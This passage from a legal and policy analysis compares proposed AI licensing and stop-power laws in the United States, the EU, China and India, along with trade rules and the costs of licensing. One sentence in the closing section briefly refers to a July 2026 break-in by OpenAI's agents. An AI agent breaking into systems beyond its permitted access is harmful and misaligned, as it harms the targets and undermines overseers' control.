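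Three months earlier, Schiff had emphasized a milder tool. In a September post, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of independent monitors who work inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, and he wanted a law requiring them at every company. If the monitors can only report, that requirement would not by itself be a license. But monitors could make a license less burdensome, because a regulator that had followed a model through training would need less time to examine the finished product.

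The burden of an approval rule depends heavily on its deadlines. If a licensing statute sets no terms of its own, the Administrative Procedure Act requires the agency to complete its proceedings on an application "within a reasonable time". A company can ask a court to compel a decision that the agency has unreasonably delayed, or challenge a refusal as arbitrary. These defaults would be of limited help to an AI developer, because judges often tolerate agency delays of a year or more, especially when the agency has other urgent work, and by then a frontier model would be out of date. The act also does not treat an application as approved if the agency fails to respond. A MONITOR Act without a firm deadline would therefore leave a developer waiting, and it would be open to the First Amendment objection that defeated Maryland's film censors.

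### The SAFE AI Act and the Senate draft

The SAFE AI Act would mainly impose duties on developers. Under the outline its three House sponsors released on 19 November, developers would have to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their models, with civil penalties for violations. In her office's announcement, Rep. Sara Jacobs also describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The July FRONTIER Act sets a different standard for emergency orders. "Serious" could cover a danger well short of that act's 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, while "immediate" seems to require more urgency than its "present or impending". The final bill may use different words, since the sponsors are still asking experts for comments.

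Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said in the same announcement that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. This implies that companies would have to prepare evidence before release and have an outsider check it, but would not have to wait for an official's approval.

One part of the draft could still become a licensing requirement. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. If the regulator barred a developer from training a model that scores above a certain level on a test of hacking or AI research, and raised that level only when the developer showed that its safeguards were adequate, the developer would need permission to train each more capable model, even though it had needed none to release its existing ones. If the regulator instead set a fixed schedule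 for everyone, no one would have to apply. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if the bill became law on 1 March 2027, developers would not face them until about September 2028.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, led the negotiations. Under their draft, a company could challenge the government's decision in federal court. The draft would also impose a duty of care, requiring developers of the most capable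 models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests, and they had published no text. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The power to block a release is pre-clearance if a developer has to wait until the experts finish, but a stop order if it may release its model unless officials object. A duty of care, by contrast, works mostly through liability.

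Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced another bill in July with Republican support. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Developers could release any model without testing it first, as long as they were able to shut it down.

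### Dario Amodei's plan

Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has moved in the opposite direction from Altman. In 2025 he asked Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. His proposal did not require official approval.

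In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the draft's power to stop a model applied only to dangers on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it would in effect have made the Commerce Department the only agency with such a power. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder than it already was to keep a dangerous model off the market.

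The second criticism is plausible, because a bill that limits the government to one procedure rules out others, including the export controls that officials had used against Anthropic in June. But the FRONTIER Act's exclusive-means clause does the same for the risks it covers, so this feature alone does not make Anthropic's draft weaker than that act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that within days the company promised to revise the draft.

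Amodei went further in the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, though the findings of a Senate bill published on GovInfo quote him as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too.

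The waiting period would regulate internal use, which rules on release do not cover. If a company finished such a model on 1 March and the wait began that day, it could start using the model to develop its successor on 30 April under a 60-day wait, or on 30 May under a 90-day one. The company would not need approval and would know the date in advance. But if officials could use those weeks to decide whether to block the next training run, the plan would come close to a license that the government grants by not objecting.

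### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the most restrictive proposal on 3 September. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Unlike a licensing requirement, a prohibition gives officials no power to grant exceptions.

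*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and the second covers one that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second definition is so wide that a prosecutor could argue the ban covered products already on sale, since the best models of late 2026 already match skilled people at many kinds of programming, mathematics and scientific calculation. A court might read "cognitive performance and capabilities" more strictly, but a developer would be taking a large risk. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that the penalties would be on a par with those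 for illegally developing nuclear weapons, which current federal law punishes with at least 25 years in prison.

The bill would pause work on advanced AI short of superintelligence until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes the regulator as a cabinet-level agency. If developers needed its approval to proceed, the bill would create a license that covered development as well as release, the broadest in any of these proposals. The pause would continue for the whole industry if Congress delayed the agency's budget or the Senate refused to confirm its head, whereas a slow agency under an ordinary license holds back only the models awaiting review.

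### Comparing the terms

The table sets out the main terms. A dash means that a term is unsettled, unpublished or unconfirmed.

| Proposal | Models covered | Stage controlled | Standard | Time limit and effect of silence | Appeals and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluation bill | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Release | Developer takes part in testing and supplies information | No deadline for the tests | At least $1 million a day |
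| MONITOR Act | Most advanced models | Release | Government approval | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Emergency stops; growth in capability | Serious and immediate danger, for stops | Developer may proceed unless officials act | Civil penalties |
| Senate draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Release | Government judges the model unsafe | — | Challenge in federal court |
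| Amodei's plan | Frontier companies' models | Training and internal use | Risky training, for blocks | Wait of 60 to 90 days before internal use | — |
| Ban on superintelligence | Superintelligence; other advanced AI | Development and deployment | No exceptions for superintelligence; future rules for the rest | Pause lasts until the regulator is ready | Comparable to nuclear weapons offenses |

The next table compares the proposals with the four elements of a license. For the ban on superintelligence, it covers only the review of other advanced AI after the pause.

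| Proposal | Permission needed? | Before the company acts? | Can officials refuse? | Legal penalty? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | License |
| Ban on superintelligence | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably a license |
| Risk evaluation bill | No, but testing is compulsory | Yes | Only if the developer fails to comply | Yes | Compulsory testing |
| Senate draft | — | Yes | Yes | — | License or stop power |
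| SAFE AI Act | No, unless growth limits work case by case | Not for emergency stops | They can stop a model | Yes | Stop power |
| Amodei's plan | No | A fixed wait | They can block training | — | Stop power with a waiting period |

Only the MONITOR Act clearly requires approval. Its penalties matter less to this classification than they might seem to, because any approval rule needs enforcement to have an effect. The Senate draft is the hardest to classify. It gives the government power to stop models, but its negotiators could turn it into a license by adding one sentence that requires developers to wait for the test results.

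### Which bans would block them

The type of proposal matters most if an agency tries to adopt it without a new law. Suppose Congress has already passed a flat prohibition on requiring approval, and the Commerce Department then announces rules. The prohibition would block rules like the MONITOR Act's and probably any system of model reviews like the one Sanders and Casar want. If it covered approvals "under whatever name", it would also stop the department from using compulsory tests to delay a release indefinitely. It would not block a fixed waiting period or an emergency order against one dangerous model. Opponents of those measures would need a broader ban on any restriction of a model, or an exclusive-means clause.

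Most of these bans would not stop an approval requirement that Congress enacted. An executive order directs how officials use their existing powers, which a new statute can change. If the MONITOR Act became law, the Commerce Department would have to run the approval system even if an executive order still barred agencies from licensing AI. The weaker licensing clause in the June 2026 order would not conflict with the act.

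A president could weaken a law requiring approval for AI models by not enforcing it. The law that required TikTok's sale took effect on 19 January 2025. The next day President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he extended the delay several times while the app stayed available. He could do the same for AI developers, but relying on that would be risky for them, because the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty and a later president might decide to seek one.

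The new act would also override an earlier statutory ban, but the ban could still influence how a court reads a vague law. If Congress first banned licensing and then passed the risk evaluation bill, a developer could argue that "taking part" in tests must not mean waiting for a good result. A judge would have good reason to agree, because that reading would let both laws operate. The same argument could limit a loosely worded Senate bill to a stop power. It would fail against the MONITOR Act, because a duty to obtain approval conflicts with a ban on such duties however a court reads it.

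A denial of funds has an advantage over the other statutory bans. Congress passes spending laws every year, so a clause that denied money for AI licensing could be newer than the licensing law. Opponents who lost the vote on the MONITOR Act in 2027 could try to add such a clause to the next year's spending law. The clause would have to cover enforcement as well as applications to avoid the problem with the 1992 firearms clause.

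Only the Constitution would bind Congress permanently. The MONITOR Act would be safest under the First Amendment if it included the Freedman safeguards. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill looks more vulnerable if it applies to research code, because courts have treated such code as partly expressive and the pause would stop work without any finding that a particular project was dangerous.

### Prospects after the 2026 elections

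None of these bills is likely to pass in its current form. The Congress that received them ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act with a month left, so it is in practice a proposal for the next Congress, where a sponsor would have to reintroduce it. Hawley and Blumenthal would also have to reintroduce theirs.

The November elections gave Democrats control of the next Congress, which improves the chances of a hearing and a committee vote. Cruz will lose the power to set the Commerce Committee's agenda. He canceled a vote on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September he said only that the committee might take up AI. Democratic leaders could move faster, but a bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so it would need some Republican support, and Trump can veto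 it.

A licensing law would struggle to overcome those obstacles. Hawley, a Republican, supports strict controls, but no other Republican sponsored his bill when he introduced it. David Sacks has assured the industry that Trump would not allow a licensing regime, but the president's record is less clear, since his administration held back models from two companies in June. The administration acted at its own discretion, whereas the MONITOR Act would put the decision under a statute that developers could enforce in court.

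A power to order a model stopped is much more likely to become law than an approval requirement. Republicans helped write the SAFE AI Act, the Senate draft and Lieu's bill, and the head of a leading AI company has proposed his own version. Supporters of a licensing ban might accept a stop power in exchange for keeping approval requirements out of the same bill. A serious incident during the talks could disrupt that deal, particularly if anyone could download the model that caused it, because a stop order would have come too late.

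## Bans and approval rules outside the United States

Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive 2000/31/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000), known as the e-Commerce Directive, bars member states from requiring "prior authorisation" to start or run a service just because it is online. National parliaments cannot repeal this ban, and companies can invoke it in national courts. China, by contrast, requires official clearance before most public chatbots can launch, and India briefly asked for something similar in 2024.

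### The European ban and its exceptions

Article 4 protects "information society services". EU law defines these as services that companies normally provide for pay, at a distance, by electronic means and at a customer's individual request. Paid access to a model through a chatbot or an API fits this definition. A free chatbot probably does too, because advertisers or business customers often pay for it indirectly.

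The article also forbids "any other requirement having equivalent effect", which should cover a registration that companies must wait for officials to approve.

The e-Commerce Directive excludes some subjects, including taxation, gambling and data protection. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The directive did not prevent this order because the authority acted under data protection law. Article 4 also exempts telecommunications licenses and any permit scheme that is not "specifically and exclusively targeted" at online services. For example, a pharmacy that needs a license to sell medicines over the counter still needs it to sell them online.

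The Court of Justice of the European Union relied on the exemption for general permit schemes in a dispute over taxi apps. Romania already required taxi dispatchers to hold a permit, and in 2017 Bucharest extended the requirement to smartphone apps. Star Taxi App, whose software connected passengers with licensed drivers, argued that Article 4 forbade this. The court rejected the argument in *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 3 December 2020* (2020) because the city had only applied an existing permit to a new kind of dispatcher.

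The company still had a good case under the Services Directive, which limits permits that fall outside Article 4. Bucharest required dispatchers to communicate with drivers by two-way radio, which serves no purpose for an app that finds drivers by smartphone. The judges held that a permit may not depend on technical requirements unsuited to the service, and left the Romanian court to apply that rule.

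Article 3 of the e-Commerce Directive gives further protection to companies based in another member state. In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled that France could not require Airbnb, whose European company is Irish, to hold an estate agent's license, because France had not notified the European Commission of the requirement (EUbusiness, *Airbnb does not need estate agent's licence, rules EU Court*, 2019). Airbnb could rely on that failure in court even though the French law was older than the directive. In 2024 the court also rejected Italian rules for platforms based elsewhere in the EU (Agence Europe, *Court of Justice of EU reaffirms principle of free movement of services*, 2024). Those rules only required platforms to register, file reports and pay fees, according to Songe-Møller's *European Court reaffirms home state regulation for digital platforms*.

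A member state can still act against a particular foreign service that endangers public security, public health or consumers. Unless the matter is urgent, it must first notify the Commission and ask the service's home country to act. In June 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that France may order Czech pornography sites to verify their users' ages if it meets these conditions, according to the court's press release *Information society services* (2026).

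An exception in EU law lets a member state restrict a particular chatbot run from another member state. Suppose a developer runs its European business from Dublin, and its chatbot is helping intruders break into French hospitals. France could ask Ireland to intervene, then restrict the chatbot if Ireland did too little. In an emergency, France could act first and explain afterward. But it could not use the exception to make every foreign chatbot apply for approval, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Google Ireland* (2023) that the exception does not allow general rules for a whole category of services.

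### Whether the ban would reach a national AI license

If France required companies to get an agency's approval before offering an AI chatbot online, Article 4 would almost certainly forbid the requirement, since it would target only online services. Article 4 would protect Mistral, a developer based in Paris, as well as foreign companies, because the court found in the Star Taxi App case that Article 4 is not limited to providers from other member states. France also could not rely on the public security exception, which applies to Article 3 and not to Article 4. It might argue that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, but the court has repeatedly held that citing national security does not by itself free a government from EU law.

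The result is less certain if France requires approval for every frontier model, whether the developer offers it through an API, installs it on a customer's computers or builds it into a machine. That law would not be aimed exclusively at online services, so Article 4 might not apply. A broader license could therefore be easier for France to defend. France would still have to show under the Services Directive that inspection after release would come too late, which is easier to show for downloadable weights than for a chatbot.

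A license for training is even further from the text of Article 4, because a company that trains a model is not yet serving a customer. The developer could reply that the rule has an equivalent effect, since developers can't offer a new chatbot without first training its model. No court has decided whether Article 4 covers training licenses.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 closes much of this gap. Its common rules prevent member states from adding their own restrictions, according to an introductory note published with the act's text, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*. A French license could therefore conflict with the AI Act even if it fell outside Article 4. The act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so France could still require licenses for those.

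A developer could also win on procedure. Member states must send the Commission drafts of rules aimed specifically at online services, and a court may not enforce such a rule against a company if the government did not send the draft. This would delay a government that missed the requirement, but a government can avoid the delay by sending the draft.

None of these rules stops the EU from creating its own license. If the Commission proposed one, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, could adopt it for all member states. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but it allows proportionate restrictions. EU lawmakers relied on that allowance in July 2026, when they banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent. They would probably defend a license for dangerous models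 on the same grounds.

### Why the AI Act does not license general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks, and puts extra duties on those that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the main American bills.

A developer that learns on 10 January 2027 that its next model will pass this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, by 24 January. It must also document the model, test it for dangerous behavior, reduce the serious risks it finds and protect the weights from theft. If it has done all this by 1 March, it can release the model that day, even if no official has answered the notification or read the documents. The rules combine notification with safety duties but lack the main element of a license, because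 the company never needs permission.

The European Union's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024) lets the Commission request that a developer reduce a systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By contrast, when American officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, no known law penalized refusal.

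The 2026 amendments left Article 93 unchanged, but the Commission could enforce the rules on models only from August 2026. More detailed procedures took effect on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they cover how a developer must give evaluators access to a model and how it can respond to preliminary findings before any fine. Article 93 also lets the Commission hold talks with the developer before making a formal request, and the developer may offer commitments to avoid one.

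The European Union's amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), strengthened control over finished products. The Commission's AI Office now has exclusive authority over most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. The office can inspect the company's premises, demand access to the system and take it off the market. A company that defies an order may owe daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

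These powers cannot bring back weights that people have already downloaded. The EU has accepted this risk by relying on the developer's own tests before release.

European officials can also delay a product even if they have no power to license it. In June 2024, Ireland's data protection regulator asked Meta to postpone training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta agreed, and held back its AI assistant in Europe until the following March. The e-Commerce Directive offers little help against such a request because it does not cover data protection.

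### High-risk systems that need a certificate

The EU's AI Act requires checks before sale for systems it classes as high-risk, which it defines mostly by their use. For many of them, such as software that ranks job applicants, the developer assesses its own system, declares that it complies and enters it in an EU database, without needing an official's approval.

A smaller group needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent testing organization that a government has designated. The group includes AI safety components in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. It also includes biometric systems, such as software that infers emotions from faces, if the developer has not fully applied official technical standards. The EU has been slow to produce those standards. If they are still missing when the rules begin to apply, developers of biometric systems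 will have to use a notified body.

The 2026 amendments added a special assessment procedure for companies that build such a system on their own general-purpose model. The AI Office is responsible for the assessment, but the Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, and the developer pays for it. The assessment must establish that the system complies with the act and "may be placed on the market".

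This meets all four elements of a license. The developer needs a certificate before it sells the system, the notified body can refuse one, and a company that sells without it faces a fine. The notified body may be private, but it acts on the Commission's behalf, and its refusal blocks sales just as an official's would. The license covers only the biometric system, so the developer may still release the underlying model for other uses.

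Companies do not yet have to follow these rules. The amendments postponed the requirements for biometric and most other stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### China's filing system

China's rules on public generative AI services took effect in August 2023. They apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, a description broad enough to cover almost any general chatbot. They do not cover research or tools a company uses only internally.

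A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public first carries out a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard sets out what the company must check. It samples at least 4,000 items of its training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It then asks the model at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must pass. The model must also decline at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

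The company submits the results to its provincial internet regulator, which reviews them and can test the model itself. The application then goes to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. If the agency accepts the filing, it gives the service a number and adds it to a public list. The company must display the model's name and number in the product.

A company that builds an app on another company's filed model, for example through an API, follows a shorter process. It registers with the local regulator and does not need its own national filing.

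Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by advising companies individually (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). That figure is an average, not a deadline, so a company may wait longer to open its chatbot, and it cannot treat a lack of response as approval.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps had completed local registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The number of filed services had grown by two-thirds from 748 at the end of 2025, a total given in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Foreign companies file too. Apple completed a filing in November to extend its AI service to tablets and laptops,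 according to a headline on the business news site Yicai, which also covered the notice in *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The regulator accepts many services, but these totals don't include those it turned away or companies that gave up.

This procedure is a license if a company cannot release its model without a number. The Chinese term for it means "filing for the record", which suggests simple notification. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that regulators turned it into licensing by withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology. Loesel works for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that wanted to discourage a similar review in the United States, but Chinese companies' behavior supports the claim. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, announced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March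 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when the first group of companies received clearance.

The national filing is a license in practice under the four-element test. A company needs the regulator's acceptance before opening the service to the public, and the regulator can withhold it. The regulator can also penalize a company that launches without acceptance, including by suspending the service. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. That total is not limited to companies that failed to file.

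China also has a rule against licensing under another name. Its Administrative Licensing Law of 2003 bars ministries from creating new licenses through their own regulations, and the AI rules of 2023 are ministry regulations. In 2022 the State Council, China's cabinet, told agencies that requiring people to apply for and get approval before they act is disguised licensing, even if an agency calls it filing or certification. The AI filing requirement seems to fit that description, yet it has continued for more than three years. A company could challenge it in court, but few would risk a fight with the regulator that controls access to their market. The government is working on a general AI law, which could give the system a firmer legal basis.

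The filing system is a poor template for controlling the dangers that most concern American supporters of licensing. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks, mainly forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. It does not require testing whether a model can break into hospital networks. The rules also cover services for the public in mainland China, so a developer can apparently publish a model's weights for the world to download without filing first. Some Chinese experts want earlier checks for severe dangers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

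### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent large online platforms an advisory asking them to get the government's "explicit permission" before making "under-testing" or unreliable AI models available to Indian users. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible and report back within 15 days. A week earlier, a minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law after its chatbot Gemini gave an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

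The advisory called for permission before release and implied that officials could refuse, but it included no application process, timeline for decisions or definition of "under-tested". Every language model makes mistakes, so the word "unreliable" could have covered them all. The legal basis was also weak, because the ministry relied on rules that platforms must follow to avoid liability for their users' content, and those rules do not mention a license for software.

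Founders and investors objected at once. Within days the minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the advisory was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to startups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that kept the labels and dropped the request for permission.

India has since preferred to regulate AI through existing laws. The ministry's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 advised against a separate AI law for the time being and favored voluntary measures. In February 2026 the government required platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video, but it did not bring back approval before release. Nothing in Indian law specifically forbids AI licensing, so this policy will last only as long as the government prefers it. In 2024 the government dropped the permission rule in response to public criticism, probably sooner than a court could have struck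 it down.

### What trade agreements allow

Trade agreements generally allow for governments licensing some businesses, and mainly require governments to treat foreign applicants fairly. The US–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which took effect in 2020, limits one condition that an AI license might include. Under Article 19.16, none of the three countries may demand the source code of software owned by a person from another member country, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software.

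If the United States required Cohere, an AI developer based in Toronto, to pass a hacking test before releasing a model to Americans, the article would not apply, because officials can run the test through an API. The risk evaluation bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal goes further and would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code. If Cohere had to hand over source code to sell its model, Canada could argue that the United States had broken the agreement. A demand for the weights alone would be easier to defend, since they are not source code in the usual sense.

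The article has an exception that could cover the bill. A regulator may require source code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", if it protects the code from unauthorized disclosure. The United States could argue that testing each model is a specific examination. Canada could respond that a demand made of every frontier developer is the kind of general condition the article forbids. Canada's reading seems better, because otherwise a government could avoid the article by calling any routine demand an examination.

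Even if Canada won that argument, the United States could invoke a broader exception for measures that a government itself "considers necessary" to protect its essential security. A trade panel would find it hard to second-guess that judgment for a model with advanced hacking ability. Cohere could not bring the case, because only governments can enforce the article. The American law that implements the agreement also bars private lawsuits based on it and gives federal statutes priority over it. Canada's remedy would be to suspend trade benefits, such as low tariffs on some American goods.

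The EU's trade agreement with the United Kingdom has a bar on licensing similar to Article 4. Neither side may require prior authorization for a service "solely on the ground that the service is provided online". Unlike Article 4, this bar binds the EU itself, but it is narrow. An EU license based on what a model can do would not be required solely because the model is provided online.

The United States has become more wary of such limits. In October 2023, it withdrew its support for source code rules in World Trade Organization talks, saying it needed room to regulate technology at home.

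### Who is bound and who can enforce the limits

| Limit on licensing | Who is bound | By what | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 of the e-Commerce Directive | EU member states | EU law | Companies in national courts; the Commission |
| Common rules of the AI Act | EU member states | EU law | Companies in national courts; the Commission |
| China's rule against disguised licensing | Ministries and local agencies | A 2003 statute and a 2022 cabinet notice | Mainly the State Council |
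| India's current policy | Nobody | Government guidelines | Nobody |
| Source code article | United States, Mexico and Canada | Trade agreement | The other member governments |
| EU–UK rule on online services | The EU and the United Kingdom | Trade agreement | The other side |

The European ban is the firmest of these because protected companies can enforce it and the governments it binds cannot repeal it. In both respects, it resembles an act of Congress that preempts state licenses.

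## What a ban gains and what it costs

European lawmakers barred member states from licensing online services but kept the power to create an EU license themselves. A general ban on AI licensing goes further, because it rests on the assumption that approval before release does more harm than good even for the most dangerous models. That assumption is reasonable for many models that customers use through an API, since officials can still cut off access later, but it is hard to defend for powerful models with downloadable weights. Requiring a license for releases, however, would probably have changed little about the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 or the company's decision that September to shelve a finished model.

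### Leverage over developers

The political case for a ban is that approval gives officials leverage. A developer earns nothing from a finished model while it waits, so officials can win concessions that have little to do with safety by delaying approval, without ever refusing it. Loesel imagines officials who begin by asking whether a model has guardrails against helping to build cyber weapons, and a later administration that tells the developer to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X." A company that will need approval again next year has good reason not to complain.

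A careful licensing statute can make abuse less likely by letting officials test only for listed abilities, so that a demand about a model's opinions is plainly unlawful. The developer may still give in, for fear that suing would hurt its next application. But a ban on licensing wouldn't remove the government's leverage either, because agencies would still buy AI services and enforce export law, and they have used both powers against Anthropic.

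A ban could even make matters worse if officials who lack an open procedure turn to informal pressure. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, it wanted to approve access customer by customer. That is closer control than most licenses give, since a license normally covers a product and not each buyer. Congress had not banned licensing at the time, so a ban did not cause this episode. Officials feared a model and had no procedure for dealing with it, and a ban would prolong that situation. A licensing law might not end informal pressure either, because officials who can refuse a license are in a stronger position to ask for favors.

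### Who can afford to comply

Supporters of a ban also argue that licensing protects large companies, which can afford staff to handle applications. Just Security sees a similar danger in the selection of "trusted partners" under the June executive order. One law firm advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances. OpenAI, which planned to lobby for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, published a policy paper on the day the order was signed. Just Security suspects that leading firms welcome such arrangements partly because they keep competitors out.

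Belfield replies that a rule limited to the largest training runs would affect only companies that can afford to comply. Belfield estimates that such runs will soon cost billions of dollars, and compliance would add only a small fraction to that. This is convincing as long as the threshold rises with the industry, as Belfield intends. A law that fixed it at 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cover more firms every year as computing got cheaper. Small companies can also be harmed without needing a license, as Legion was when it lost access to Fable 5.

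If a license required effective protection against misuse, no open-weight model with dangerous abilities could qualify, however much its developer spent, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the research group fast.ai, recommends regulating applications of AI, so that the people most responsible for a harm are directly liable. This works well when a hospital installs a faulty diagnostic tool, but it does much less about someone who downloads a model to attack the hospital, because the attacker is already breaking the law and may live abroad.

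The same facts support the main argument against a ban. When OpenAI delayed an open model in 2025 for more safety tests, Sam Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", in a post quoted by Samaa TV. If nobody can make an open model safe after release, any effective check has to come earlier. The objection that open developers cannot comply is therefore a strong argument against licensing all open models, but a weak one against licensing only those that have shown a dangerous ability in tests. Even a narrow license would have a drawback, because researchers and defenders value models they can inspect and run privately. It also couldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing similar weights.

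### What drug approval shows about delay

A review also delays beneficial models, including those that defend against attacks. Partners who were using Mythos 5 to secure their own software lost access to it because of the export letter of June 2026. Nobody has measured the harm from such delays in AI, but economists have studied similar delays for medicines.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug makers fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. The median review fell from 26.6 months before the reform to 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. This suggests that much of the earlier delay came from having too few reviewers and no deadlines rather than from the approval requirement itself. Congress could fund an AI agency the same way. But even a 9.9-month review would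 be far too slow for AI, since OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra within about four months of each other.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the economic gains from faster reviews, which gave earlier access to new drugs, were equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs submitted under the reform and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused a loss of at most about 56,000 years of life, which they called an extreme upper bound. Philipson and Sun make a similar comparison in dollars, with a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The lowest gain exceeds the highest cost by $1.4 billion.

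The two estimates share an author and concern the same reform, so they are not independent. They also depend on how many deaths are attributed to Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. If that number is high enough, the gain becomes a loss. One very dangerous AI model could likewise determine whether a ban on licensing produces a net gain or a net loss.

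Faster review may also reduce safety. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites a study in which drugs that received the FDA's faster priority review were twice as likely to need changes to their safety labels later. But priority drugs also helped patients more, with a median benefit of 0.175 years of healthy life (about nine weeks), compared with two or three days for drugs under standard review. The FDA chooses promising drugs for priority review, so the comparison doesn't show that speed caused either difference.

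All of this research compares slow drug approval with faster approval. It doesn't show the effects of selling drugs without approval, so it supports strict deadlines for an AI license more than a ban on licensing. Drugs, like supplements, mainly endanger the people who take them, whereas a dangerous model threatens bystanders.

### Whether tests predict harm

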